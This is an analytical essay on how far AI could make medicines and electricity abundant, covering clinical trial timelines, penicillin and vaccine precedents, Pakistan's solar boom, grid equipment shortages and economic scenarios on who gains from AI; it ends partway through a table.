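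The paper in *Nature Medicine* reported that patients on the highest single dose, 60 mg once a day, gained an average of 98.4 ml, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.9 to 185.9. Patients on the placebo lost 20.3 ml, with an interval from −116.1 to 75.6 (AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* quotes both results). The difference is 118.7 ml, and combining the two intervals gives a rough range of −11 to 248 ml, so the trial doesn't rule out that the drug has no effect.

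The trial's main purpose was to check safety. Side effects were about as common on the drug as on the placebo, according to AJMC, though Drug Discovery and Development reports that liver damage and diarrhoea were the most common treatment-related reasons for stopping. Patients on 60 mg also reported that their coughing had improved, but the other quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive.

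Rentosertib had no phase 3 results by late 2026. The researchers want longer trials with more patients from around the world. These may need to be about as large as the trial of nerandomilast, a rival drug that the FDA approved for the same disease in 2025. Boehringer Ingelheim tested it on 1,177 people and measured the main result after a year. Recruiting that many patients is also slow, since rentosertib's trial enrolled only about three at each of its 22 sites.

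Across the wider pipeline, too, few AI-enabled drugs have completed trials beyond phase 1. Haque and Sai-Palm counted these drugs in *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, for the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. According to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), 117 drugs from 63 companies had entered human trials, 60 of them had completed phase 1, and only 8 had completed a later stage. Many of these drugs entered trials recently, so the low number of later-stage completions does not mean the rest failed. If they succeed as often as other drugs, at about 10%, the 117 will eventually produce about 12 approved medicines, or about 23 if the success rate doubles. For comparison, the FDA approves around 50 new drugs in a typical year.

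Any claim that an AI-discovered drug has been approved is open to dispute, because the FDA doesn't record whether a company used AI and each tracker defines "AI-discovered" differently. Early in 2020, the British company BenevolentAI used AI to identify baricitinib, an existing arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. The FDA approved that use in 2022. Anyone who counts new uses for old drugs can call this the first AI success, but nobody can yet point to a drug that AI designed from scratch and that doctors routinely prescribe.

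### Could a trial take one year?

Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it does more good than harm. He argues that drugs that work really well are approved much faster. He thinks about a year from start to finish is realistic for a very effective drug, and that COVID-19 vaccines could arguably have been approved in about two months.

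He made a similar prediction in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Ruxandra Teslo, who has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, disagreed in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), arguing that he confuses a trial's chance of success with the time it takes. Better drugs raise the chance of success, but the time depends on recruiting patients, satisfying regulators and waiting for the body to respond.

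Osteoporosis, which weakens bones, is Teslo's main example. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and testing drugs on them predicts so well which will work that 83.7% of phase 3 trials succeed, compared with an average of about 57.8%. Yet those trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Fractures are uncommon even among people at high risk, so researchers must wait for enough to occur. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

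Teslo is right that a high success rate doesn't make a trial short. But Amodei's essay is about how well a drug works, which is a separate matter from how likely it is to work at all. For an uncommon event such as a fracture, the approximate number of people a trial needs in each of its two groups is

n = 10.5 × (2 − e) ÷ (e² × p)

where p is the share of untreated people who would have a fracture during the trial and e is the share of fractures the drug prevents. The 10.5 gives the trial a 90% chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard. If 1% of untreated people have a fracture each year, the results are:

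| Fractures prevented | People needed in a three-year trial | Time needed with 13,200 people |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13,200 | 3 years |
| 50% | 4,200 | 11 months |
| 90% | 950 | Under 3 months |

The 1% rate is invented, but the first row falls within Teslo's range for real trials. The last row supports Amodei, since a trial could show very quickly that a drug works if it prevented nine in ten fractures.

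In practice the trial would take longer. Bones need months to grow stronger, so no drug could prevent 90% of fractures from the first day. Researchers would probably compare the new drug with existing drugs rather than a placebo, and patients on those already have fewer fractures. Finding rare side effects also takes a large trial. A trial must give the drug to about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. Some harms also appear late. Doctors did not notice that certain osteoporosis drugs could cause rare fractures of the thigh bone until patients had taken them for years.

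The size and length of a drug trial depend as much on what it measures as on how well the drug works. Novo Nordisk showed in a 68-week trial of 1,961 people that semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic and Wegovy, causes weight loss. To show that the same drug also reduces heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease, the company needed to follow 17,604 people for an average of more than three years.

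### Faster measurements and faster permission

A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement that reliably predicts an outcome patients care about. An osteoporosis trial that measures bone density instead of fractures, for example, might need hundreds of people and a year or two. AI could help find surrogate endpoints by analysing data from many old trials.

Better analysis alone would not have persuaded the FDA to accept bone density as a measure, though. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to win that acceptance, and blames the delay on data scattered among rival companies, a lack of funding and a slow, opaque process. Companies have little reason to pay for a measure that their competitors can then use for free.

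Surrogates can also mislead. In the 1980s researchers gave women with osteoporosis sodium fluoride, which raised the density of their spines by about 35% over four years. Spinal fractures did not fall significantly, and the women had more fractures elsewhere, because the new bone was dense but weak. An AI that understood bone well might have predicted this, but regulators would have needed evidence from patients before trusting the prediction.

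Shorter trials would also change which drugs companies develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that the FDA accepted quick surrogate endpoints for about 92% of approvals in blood cancers and only about half of those in solid tumours, and that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research spending. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner would raise investment by 7 to 23%. If AI improved drugs but trials stayed the same, companies would keep investing in diseases where trials give quick results. Drugs for ageing would be at the other extreme, since it could take decades to show that they lengthen life. Amodei agrees that this is difficult and hopes for reliable biological markers of ageing.

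Governments could also let early trials start sooner, which would require no new science. In Australia, most of these trials need approval only from an ethics committee. The company then notifies the national regulator, which can still inspect or stop the trial. In the United States, the FDA and a local review board both examine the plan first. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that Australian sites start giving patients the drug about twice as fast, though this is weak evidence for the exact figure.

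The largest benefit of quick, small trials may be better data for AI. Most AI systems for drug development learn from cells and animals, which are imperfect guides to people. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* argues more broadly that even a superintelligent AI probably couldn't reach its full potential in biology with so few good datasets. Quick, small trials would provide some of the missing data. Until companies run them, AI is unlikely to predict results well enough to make large trials a formality.

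On Sertkaya and Berger's averages, cutting all human trials to one year would reduce the time from laboratory to approval from 9.8 years to about five, a larger reduction than instant laboratory work would bring. AI may well shorten trials this much for infections and some cancers, where strong drugs show their effects quickly. It is much less likely to do so for osteoporosis, heart disease or ageing unless regulators accept earlier measurements.

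### Penicillin, 1928 to 1944

In September 1928, Alexander Fleming noticed in London that a mould had killed the bacteria around it. He could not purify the substance responsible, penicillin, and for a decade hardly anyone tried to turn it into a medicine. Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and Norman Heatley took up the work at Oxford in 1939. In May 1940 they gave eight mice a deadly infection and treated four of them with penicillin. By the next morning, only the four treated mice were alive.

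That result was clear without statistical analysis, and penicillin is the kind of drug Amodei has in mind. But the Oxford team had too little of it. In February 1941 they treated Albert Alexander, a policeman with a severe infection, and he began to recover. They extracted the drug from his urine to use it again, but it ran out, and he died in March.

Florey and Heatley took the mould to the United States that summer. At a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, researchers found that feeding it corn-steep liquor, a waste product of starch-making, raised the yield about tenfold. They later found a more productive strain on a mouldy cantaloupe. Companies learned to grow the mould throughout deep tanks instead of only on the surface of shallow trays. Pfizer, which knew about fermentation from making citric acid, converted an old ice factory in Brooklyn into a penicillin plant, which opened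 in March 1944.

American penicillin output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944 and more than 6,800 billion in 1945. A unit is 0.6 micrograms, so this was about 13 kg of pure drug, then one tonne, then four tonnes. Output grew 79-fold in 1944 and about fourfold in 1945. The Allies had 2.3 million doses ready for the Normandy landings in June 1944.

Knowledge was the main limit for most of those sixteen years. Nobody knew at first how to purify the drug, or later how to grow enough of the mould. Factories became the limit only around 1943, and wartime governments kept money and patents from delaying them much. An AI scientist might have seen the importance of Fleming's mould in 1929 and saved most of the following decade. It could also have suggested foods and strains to try, but someone would still have had to grow each batch for days to test it.

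Penicillin is therefore a good precedent for rapid abundance, but companies built the deep tanks quickly because they already had fermentation experts and suitable equipment. A drug that needs a new kind of factory might take much longer.

### COVID-19 vaccines, 2020 to 2022

Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and two days later Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on the design of their vaccine. The first volunteer received it on 16 March. The similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech won American authorisation on 11 December, eleven months after the genome appeared. (Amodei's figure for approval is nine months.)

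Designing the vaccine took days in 2020 because the hard research was already done. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown in 2005 how to alter messenger RNA so that it provoked a weaker immune reaction, and other scientists had worked out how to stabilise a coronavirus's spike protein while studying MERS, a related disease. AI might have shortened that research by years, but it could have saved little time on the design.

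The final Pfizer trial began on 27 July, and its main results came out on 18 November. About 43,000 people took part. Of the 170 who caught COVID-19, 162 had received the placebo and 8 the vaccine. The trial was quick because the effect was large and the disease was common, as the formula for fractures would predict. Governments also paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators examined the data as it arrived.

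Approval after two months, in March 2020, would have come before there was any real supply. Pfizer had hoped to make 100 million doses in 2020 but made about half that, partly because raw materials took longer to obtain than expected. Production then improved quickly. In February 2021 the company said it was cutting the time to make a batch from 110 days to about 60. AI might have found some of those improvements sooner, and saving even a month would have mattered in a pandemic.

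By the end of 2021, manufacturers had made about 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccines, enough to give two doses to roughly 70% of humanity. But fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received even one. COVAX, the international programme to supply poorer countries, had aimed to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021 but did not reach its first billion until January 2022. Rich countries had ordered early and paid in advance, and India, facing a deadly outbreak at home, stopped most exports from the world's largest vaccine maker for much of 2021.

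Patents were only part of the problem. Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but other companies still lacked its methods and equipment. Afrigen, a South African company, used public information to make a laboratory version of Moderna's vaccine by early 2022. AI could probably have sped up that work. But by the time Afrigen could have built a factory, the world had plenty of doses. The remaining obstacles in poor countries included falling demand and shortages of nurses and refrigerators.

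Factories were therefore the main limit in early 2021, but by the end of that year the main limits were contracts, export bans and money. AI would have done little about these later limits. A government may keep a dose for its own voters even if it knows exactly how many lives exporting it would save.

### GLP-1 drugs, from shortage to generics

GLP-1 is a gut hormone that reduces appetite and helps control blood sugar. Scientists identified it in the 1980s, but the body destroys it within minutes. The first drug to imitate it reached American patients only in 2005, and they had to inject it twice a day. Patients inject semaglutide, a later drug of the same type, just once a week. The FDA approved semaglutide for diabetes in December 2017 and for weight loss in June 2021.

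Far more people wanted semaglutide than Novo Nordisk could supply, and the drug was on the FDA's shortage list from 2022 until February 2025. A contractor that filled syringes for Wegovy had to stop for a while because of quality problems, and filling sterile injection pens remained a bottleneck even when there was enough of the drug. Novo Nordisk knew the product very well, had plenty of money and had strong reasons to hurry, but it still needed about three years to end the shortage.

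Much of the delay comes from the time it takes to build new plants. In 2024 Novo Nordisk announced a $4.1 billion factory for filling injection pens in Clayton, North Carolina, which it expected to finish between 2027 and 2029. Buying existing plants was quicker, so it also paid $11 billion for three that belonged to Catalent, a contract manufacturer. The purchase added more to Novo Nordisk's capacity than to the world's, because the plants had previously filled injections for other companies.

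AI could have helped by forecasting demand. If Novo Nordisk had known in 2018 how many people would want the drug, it could have started building three years earlier. But the company would have needed a very convincing forecast to justify spending billions of dollars before the weight-loss trials had finished. It also had reason to fear building too much. In September 2025, after losing customers to its rival Eli Lilly, it announced 9,000 job cuts.

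Better chemistry can also make drugs easier to manufacture. Eli Lilly developed orforglipron, a pill that acts on the same target as GLP-1 but is a small molecule, so ordinary chemical plants can make it and it doesn't need injection pens. AI could make such improvements more common if companies use it to design drugs that are easy to manufacture as well as effective. A new molecule still has to go through its own trials.

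After the shortage ended, price was the larger obstacle. Researchers writing in *JAMA Network Open* in 2024 estimated that a month's supply of semaglutide could be made and sold at a profit for between $0.89 and $4.73. Ozempic's American list price was then nearly $1,000. Semaglutide's main patents expired in India and China in March 2026, and Indian companies began selling generic versions that month. In the United States the patents last until the early 2030s, so Americans must wait several more years for generics.

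Generics will not reach everyone quickly either. More than a billion people live with obesity, and the World Health Organization estimated in December 2025 that fewer than 10% of those who could benefit from GLP-1 drugs would be getting them by 2030, even if production expanded rapidly. At $4 a month, treating a billion people would cost $48 billion a year before paying for pharmacies, clinics and doctors. The world as a whole could afford that, but many of those people live in countries whose governments spend less than $50 per person a year on all health care, which is about the price of a year's injections for one patient.

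## Electricity: cheap local power and the equipment it needs

Almost every good takes electricity to make, store or move, so cheaper power eases many kinds of scarcity at once. Turning a cubic metre of seawater into drinking water, for example, takes about 3 kilowatt-hours (kWh). In Pakistan, that much electricity costs about $1.30 from a diesel generator and about 20 cents from a home's solar panels and battery, based on prices in *The solarisation of Pakistan's energy economy*, a study for the energy think tank Ember (Jones, Imran and colleagues, 2026).

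By the weak-link arithmetic, free electricity would make Britain only about 2% richer, unless people found new uses for it, because Coyle put electricity generation at about 2% of the British economy. The gain would be much larger for people who have no electricity or depend on diesel.

Decentralised power is electricity generated close to where it is used, for example by rooftop solar panels or village grids. Solar suits this because a panel works as well alone as it does among a million, so a family or village can start small and add more later. The average Pakistani home with solar has about five panels, or 2.4 kilowatts. *Pakistan's Solar Surge* (Bazilian and Chattopadhyay, 2026) reports an import price of roughly 8 cents a watt for 2025. At that price, the five panels cost about $190, before wiring, electronics and a battery.

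Coal, gas and nuclear plants cost much more per unit of power when they are small. They also need trained operators and, usually, long power lines, and they take years to build. Pakistan's Nandipur gas plant took eight years from government approval to operation, and its Jamshoro coal plant took twelve.

### What AI has contributed so far

AI could improve solar cells and batteries, help operators run grids, make installation cheaper and speed up research on fusion. The clearest measurements are for solar cells, especially those made of perovskites, crystals that are cheap to process but wear out quickly.

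The most efficient of the recent AI-guided solar cells, which stacks perovskite on ordinary silicon, turned 32.5% of the sunlight's energy into electricity. A language model screened more than 8,000 solvents and found one that made the perovskite crystals grow better (Liu, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence-Guided Cosolvent Design for High-Performance Perovskite/Silicon Tandem Solar Cells*). *Generative AI‐Driven Accelerated Discovery of Passivation Molecules for Perovskite Solar Cells* puts the best stacked cells at close to 35%.

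Cells without the silicon layer are less efficient, and the best certified one has reached 28.0%. *Evidence-grounded large language models guide perovskite solar cell design and optimization* (Chen, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports an efficiency of 27.05%. Solar Daily reports that an AI-run robotic laboratory in Hong Kong ran 50,764 experiments on such cells and that its best certified result was 26.5%.

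For perovskite solar cells, durability matters more than another percentage point of efficiency. *Multi-agent AI toward autonomous design of perovskite solar cells* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) discusses a cell designed with a team of AI agents that started at 25.0% efficiency and kept more than 97% of that after 1,000 hours of operation at 100°C. That is impressive, but 1,000 hours is only six weeks, and buyers expect panels to last about 25 years. Heat speeds up ageing, but only years of outdoor use can show by how much.

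For batteries, Jiawei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that their AI method could predict how many charging cycles a new design would last with an error of about 7%, while cutting testing time by 98%. In fusion, HEAT-ML, a program from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory and its partners, takes a few milliseconds to calculate which parts of a reactor's wall are shielded from the plasma's heat, which previously took about 30 minutes. Both results save researchers time, but neither is a cheaper battery or a working fusion plant.

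Progress in grid control and installation is harder to measure. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that AI already monitors grid equipment for signs of failure and could help existing lines carry more power. Its survey of energy companies found that a lack of digital skills was the biggest barrier to using more AI. The American company AES uses a robot called Maximo to place panels on large solar farms, and said in 2024 that it could halve the time and cost of that work. Installing panels on a sloping roof in Lahore would be much harder for a robot.

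If rooftop solar panels became 50% more efficient, a family would need a third fewer of them for the same power. The family would save mostly on space, mounting and labour, because the panels are already cheap.

### Why building makes panels cheaper

If solar panels follow the 20% learning curve from Todd's robot forecast, ten doublings of cumulative production would bring their cost down to about 11% of today's. But ten doublings mean producing 1,024 times as many panels in total as the world has made so far. Jäger-Waldau (2026), in *Snapshot of photovoltaics*, puts the world's solar capacity at just over 2.95 terawatts (TW), after almost 0.7 TW of new installations in 2025. Using installed capacity as a rough measure of cumulative production gives:

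| Doublings from now | Solar capacity | Cost if each doubling cuts it by 20% | Cost if each doubling cuts it by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 TW | 80% of today's | 70% of today's |
| 3 | 24 TW | 51% | 34% |
| 5 | 94 TW | 33% | 17% |
| 10 | About 3,000 TW | 11% | 3% |

The first doubling would take about four years at the 2025 rate of installation, or three if installations kept growing by 15% a year. Three doublings would take about eleven years even with that growth. Ten doublings are out of reach, because they would mean 3,000 TW of panels, which would produce more than twenty times the energy the world now uses. Panels became cheap quickly partly because the industry started out tiny, so doubling its total output was easy.

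Much of the saving comes from production itself. Manufacturers learn how thinly they can slice silicon before it cracks by making millions of panels, and at that scale they can afford machines that would never pay for themselves in a small workshop. AI might find such improvements sooner, which would move the industry from the 20% column towards the 30% column, but moving down the table would still require building the panels.

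The learning curve doesn't prove that production causes the whole fall in cost, since research was going on at the same time and cheaper panels also attract more buyers. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik found in a 2018 study that research and development contributed most to the fall between 1980 and 2012, but that savings from larger factories became almost as important after 2001.

Prices can also fall faster than costs. Solar panels imported into Pakistan fell from 35 cents a watt in 2017 to about 8 cents in 2025. World solar capacity grew from roughly 0.4 TW to 2.95 TW over that time, which is almost three doublings. If each doubling had cut the price by 20%, it would have fallen only to about 18 cents. Much of the extra drop probably comes from Chinese manufacturers, who built more factories than the market needed and had to sell cheaply.

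### Pakistan's solar boom

Pakistanis took advantage of those prices to buy large quantities of solar panels. According to The Friday Times' *Pakistan's Solar Boom Is Moving Faster Than Its Power Grid* (2026), the country imported 7.6 gigawatts (GW) of panels in 2023, 16.4 GW in 2024 and 16.9 GW in 2025. Imports slowed to about 7.2 GW in the first seven months of 2026. Households, farms and businesses bought most of the panels, without any national plan.

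Jones and colleagues estimate that people in Pakistan installed 27 GW of small-scale solar in the two years to June 2025, as much capacity as all the country's operating coal, gas and oil plants. Panels produce nothing at night, so at the study's average output, 27 GW of them generate about as much electricity as 5.6 GW of conventional plants running 80% of the time. Small-scale solar still rose from 10% to 28% of the country's electricity, and total electricity use rose by 21%.

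These figures are estimates because most of the systems are unregistered. The study puts total small-scale solar at 38 GW in June 2025, but a count based on satellite images gave 27.5 GW and a survey gave 33 GW. If the lowest figure is right, solar produced about 37 terawatt-hours (TWh) that year instead of 51.

Grid electricity in Pakistan had become expensive and unreliable. Its price rose by about 155% between 2021 and 2024, as the government withdrew subsidies under an agreement with the International Monetary Fund. Customers were also paying for idle power plants, because the country had signed contracts to pay for their capacity whether or not it used them. Solar panels were free of import duty and sales tax until 2025. Power from a home solar system with a medium-sized battery now costs about 20 rupees per kWh, compared with 40 from the grid and 120 from a diesel generator.

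There were also enough people to install the panels. The World Resources Institute (WRI) describes technicians who learned on the job and from YouTube and WhatsApp groups. They sped up the boom, but some of the systems they installed may fail early.

About 18% of Pakistani households now have solar. Nearly three-quarters of them are in the countryside, where power cuts were worst, but most have higher incomes. Bazilian and Chattopadhyay report adoption of 38% among households that spend little and 88% among those that spend a lot. Those can't be shares of all Pakistani households if 18% is right, but in both sources richer families benefited more.

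Farmers also benefited. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of the country's irrigation wells running on solar rose from almost none to 61%, while diesel's share fell from 79% to 28%. One drawback is that farmers are drawing more groundwater because pumping is cheap. Solar power also now lets some rural clinics keep vaccines cold and some schools run fans during heat waves.

People who still depend on the grid have done worse. If ten customers share the fixed cost of a power line equally and three leave, each of the other seven must pay 43% more, which gives them a reason to leave too. Pakistan's government estimated in December 2024 that solar owners who sold power to the grid had shifted $563 million of costs onto other customers. The country paid about $7 billion that year under contracts for power-plant capacity, so solar worsened a problem those contracts had already created.

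The government has responded by making solar less attractive. Under net metering, a family that sent 100 kWh to the grid by day and took 100 kWh back at night paid nothing. In February 2026 the regulator replaced this with net billing, under which the utility buys a family's power for less than it charges for its own. If the utility pays 10 rupees per kWh and charges 40, the same family owes 3,000 rupees. Daily Pakistan's *Blow to Electricity Consumers as LESCO moves Solar Users From Net Metering* (2026) reported in December that Lahore's utility was moving its solar customers to the new system. *New power tariff to deter solar shift* (Rana, 2026) describes a similar plan for industry, with higher fixed charges for companies that leave the grid.

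Such rules may just lead people to buy batteries. Pakistan's battery imports more than tripled in 2025, to 4.6 gigawatt-hours, according to TaiyangNews' *Pakistan BESS Imports Surge 220% To 4.6 GWh In 2025*. But those batteries can hold only about 3% of what the country's small solar systems produce on an average day, so evening supply remains a problem. When the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut fuel supplies in 2026, solar met much of the daytime demand, but the government had to bring back power cuts after dark.

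Pakistan is strong evidence that new technology can spread quickly. Buyers needed no new power lines, and many didn't need anyone's permission. But the boom also shows that one cheap input may do little for the whole economy. Electricity use rose by 21% in two years, while GDP grew by only 5.2%. Many families got cooler homes and fewer power cuts, which matter a great deal to them but may add little to GDP.

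### Africa and the people without power

African countries may be starting to follow Pakistan. Ember and the African Tech Futures Lab estimate that Africans installed 12 GW of solar in 2025 and will install 17 GW in 2026, Down To Earth reports. About three-quarters of the capacity added between 2023 and 2025 was small-scale. In the year to June 2026, China's panel exports to Africa rose by 53% to 23 GW, according to TaiyangNews' *Africa Solar Installations Set To Hit Record 17 GW In 2026*. South Africa took 52% of the continent's panel imports in 2023 but only 20% in the latest period, so the boom has spread well beyond the region's richest large market.

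Installation figures are less certain than export figures. Ember assumes that buyers eventually install about 73% of exported panels, but the IEA estimated only 6.2 GW of new African solar in 2025. *Africa's Solar Inflection Point* (Amoah and Bazilian, 2026) reports that China has shipped 58.1 GW to Africa since 2017, while an industry association counts only 23.4 GW in operation. Some of the missing panels are probably in warehouses, and many are on roofs but have not been counted.

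Many of the buyers already had some electricity. BusinessTech's *South Africa is still the solar king, but its crown is slipping* reports that Africans spent $2.4 billion on panels in the year to June, about what it would have cost to run diesel generators for three months. This saving gives a shop with a generator a very good reason to buy solar, but it doesn't help a family that could never afford one.

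The World Bank (2026) and its partner agencies count 655 million people without electricity, more than 560 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa. According to SEforALL, an organisation that promotes access to energy, 89 million people gained electricity in 2024, but because the population also grew, the number without it fell by only 11.5 million. At that pace, reaching everyone would take 57 years.

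Panels would be a small part of the cost of bringing solar power to people without electricity in sub-Saharan Africa. Providing one 500-watt panel for every five of them would take 56 GW of panels, less than two and a half years of Africa's imports at the current rate, and cost about $6 billion. Each panel would produce about 2 kWh a day, enough for lights, phones, a fan and perhaps a small refrigerator. If a complete system with a battery cost $500 per household, the total would be $56 billion. Foreign public funding for clean energy in the world's least developed countries was $3.7 billion in 2024, 11% less than the year before.

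Loans would help, but interest is often high. A family that borrows $500 for five years pays about $13.25 a month at 20% interest and $9.44 at 5%. The lower rate saves the family the same amount as a 29% cut in the price of the equipment. On the learning curve, a price cut of that size requires about one and a half doublings of cumulative production, which could take several years.

### Transformers, turbines and queues

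Cities and heavy industry need more power than rooftops can supply. Jones and colleagues estimate that Pakistan's rooftops could produce 310 TWh a year, about six times what small-scale solar produces now, but a large factory uses far more power than its roof can provide. Large solar farms can be very cheap, but like other big power stations they need heavy electrical equipment, which is now scarce.

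Transformers raise the voltage of electricity so it can travel long distances, then lower it for use. Making large ones requires special steel and skilled workers. The law firm Foley quotes a survey by the research company Wood Mackenzie from the second quarter of 2025. The company's *Making the connection* (2025) adds a figure for switchgear, the equipment that cuts off the current when something goes wrong. In May 2026, pv magazine (2026) gave a longer wait for large American transformers. Gas turbines are scarce too. The IEA says orders rose by 70% in 2025. GE Vernova, one of the three main makers, expected to end that year with about 80 GW of orders and reservations, against planned production of about 20 GW a year.

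| Equipment | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Switchgear | 44 weeks on average | Mid-2025 |
| Power transformers | 128 weeks on average, or 2.5 years | Mid-2025 |
| Transformers that connect power plants to the grid | 144 weeks on average, or 2.8 years | Mid-2025 |
| Large transformers in the United States | Up to 4 years | May 2026 |
| GE Vernova gas turbines | About 4 years of production already sold or reserved | End of 2025 |

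With waits like these, a power station ordered today might still have no transformer in four years, the time Binder's model economy takes to double its electricity. Power Magazine reports that power transformer prices have risen 77% since 2019. Companies have responded by announcing nearly $1.8 billion of new factories in North America, but Wood Mackenzie still expects the shortage of one common type of transformer to get worse.

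A finished project may then have to wait for a connection. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 GW of power plants, batteries and large customers in connection queues worldwide. It estimates that better grid technology and more flexible rules could allow up to 1,600 GW of them to connect in the near term. For example, a solar farm could connect sooner if it agreed to reduce its output on the few days when the line was full. AI could help operators predict those days, but regulators would have to allow the arrangement.

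The grid will also need to expand. According to Energize's *Rising electricity demand exposes global grid investment shortfall*, the IEA thinks annual grid spending must rise by about half from its current $400 billion.

### Data centres and electricity bills

AI is adding to the demand for this scarce equipment. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres used 17% more electricity that year, while total electricity demand grew by 3%. The IEA expects their use to rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3% of the world's electricity. That increase is nine times what Pakistan's small solar systems produced in the year to June 2025.

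Even at a 3% share of global electricity use, data centres can strain local grids because they cluster in a few places and go up faster than power plants and lines. Their effect on bills depends on whether the local grid has spare capacity. Suppose a grid sells 1 TWh a year and has fixed costs of $100 million a year, or 10 cents per kWh. If a data centre buys another 0.25 TWh and the existing equipment can supply it, the fixed cost falls to 8 cents per kWh. If the grid must instead spend another $50 million a year on new plants and lines, and all customers share the cost, it rises to 12 cents. Regulators can prevent that increase by charging the data centre for the new equipment.

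AI has so far raised electricity bills in some places. PJM runs the grid that serves about 67 million people in the eastern United States. Its independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost of reserving power-plant capacity for the year from June 2025. That is about $140 per person, though businesses pay part of it.

### What holds back each kind of power

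Only some of the electricity people lack depends mainly on new inventions. Existing technology could supply the rest, but buyers are waiting for equipment, money or permission.

| Kind of power | Main limit in late 2026 | Evidence that would change this judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime power for homes and farms | Finance and rules, since panels are already cheap | Poor families turn down solar even when they can get cheap loans, which would point to the equipment or its upkeep |
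| Power after dark | Factories and finance, because round-the-clock supply takes more spending on batteries than on panels | Batteries become cheaper than the panels they serve, yet poor families still can't buy them, which would leave finance as the main limit |
| Power for cities and heavy industry | Factories that make transformers and turbines, then connection rules | Transformer waits fall below a year but connection queues stay long, which would make rules the main limit |
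| Fusion power, and cheap electric heat for cement kilns | Invention | A commercial plant runs reliably at a competitive price, after which the limit would be how fast companies could build more |

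## Whether the gains would reduce inequality

Suppose a family earns $4,000 a month and spends $1,500 on rent and $2,500 on everything else. AI and robots then halve the price of everything else, but people who have made money from AI bid up land prices, which raises rents by half. The family now pays $2,250 in rent and $1,250 for the rest, so it is $500 a month better off, while its landlord collects an extra $750. The family is less poor than before, but the gap between it and its landlord has grown. If the rent had doubled, the family would be $250 a month short.

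Goods can therefore get cheaper while income moves to the owners of machines, land or anything else that stays scarce. In 2026 economists published several estimates of how much income might move.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

In September, Korinek and colleagues set out three scenarios for the American economy up to 2030. In their model, AI can affect the cognitive work of managers, professionals, and sales and office staff, who make up 62% of the workforce, but not the work of everyone else, such as electricians and cooks.

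For each scenario, the economists choose how many tasks AI can do, how much of that work companies give it, how far it raises productivity, and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them. The model combines the tasks using the weak-link formula with an elasticity of 0.5. Office workers who lose their jobs need time to find other work, and some stay unemployed in the meantime.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
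|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that work AI does without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total pay, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Income from capital, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
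| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, workers get 45.2% of an economy that is 32.4% larger than it would have been without AI. Their total pay is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, at about 0.60 (0.452 × 1.324) of the output of the economy without AI. Owners of capital receive about 0.73 (0.548 × 1.324) instead of 0.40, so practically all of the extra output goes to them.

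Changes in pay differ widely between occupations, which the total for all workers doesn't show. Cognitive workers' wages are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, and 17.9% of those workers are unemployed. Wages in other jobs are 33.6% higher. Because professionals earn more than manual workers on average, this would narrow the gap between an accountant and an electrician. Both would fall further behind a large shareholder.

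Compensating cognitive workers for their losses would take about 9% of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined. The economy's total gain is nearly three times those losses, so it could cover the compensation. But Korinek and colleagues point out that no transfer of that size has ever followed a new technology.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says that the company's own economics team built the model. Anthropic sells AI and benefits if people think its product is powerful, although mass unemployment among its customers' staff would be an unusual selling point. The model's assumptions are public, and anyone can try different ones on the company's website. The economists also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose typical answers produced results close to the substantial scenario, but people's expectations are weak evidence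 of what will happen.

The five economists attach no probabilities to the scenarios. One of them, Peter McCrory, stresses in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the scenarios "are not predetermined". The model leaves out robots and the possibility that unemployed people would spend less and so cause others to lose their jobs.

### Why a slow build-out enriches the owners

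If a transformer costs $900,000 to make and sells for $1 million, its maker earns $100,000. When data centres need more transformers than the factories can produce, buyers may push the price up by 30%. If costs stay the same, the maker now earns $400,000 on each one. The high profit lasts until somebody builds enough new factories.

The same thing can happen in a whole economy. AI makes machines and computers more useful, so companies want more of them, and the owners of existing ones can charge more. Korinek and colleagues tested how much this matters by varying how readily investors supply new capital. In their main scenarios, they assume that a 1% rise in the rental price of capital increases its supply by 3%. The table shows GDP and wages in the extreme scenario under other assumptions, compared with an economy without AI.

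| Extra capital when its rental price rises by 1% | GDP | Average wage | Yearly return on capital (6.5% without AI) |
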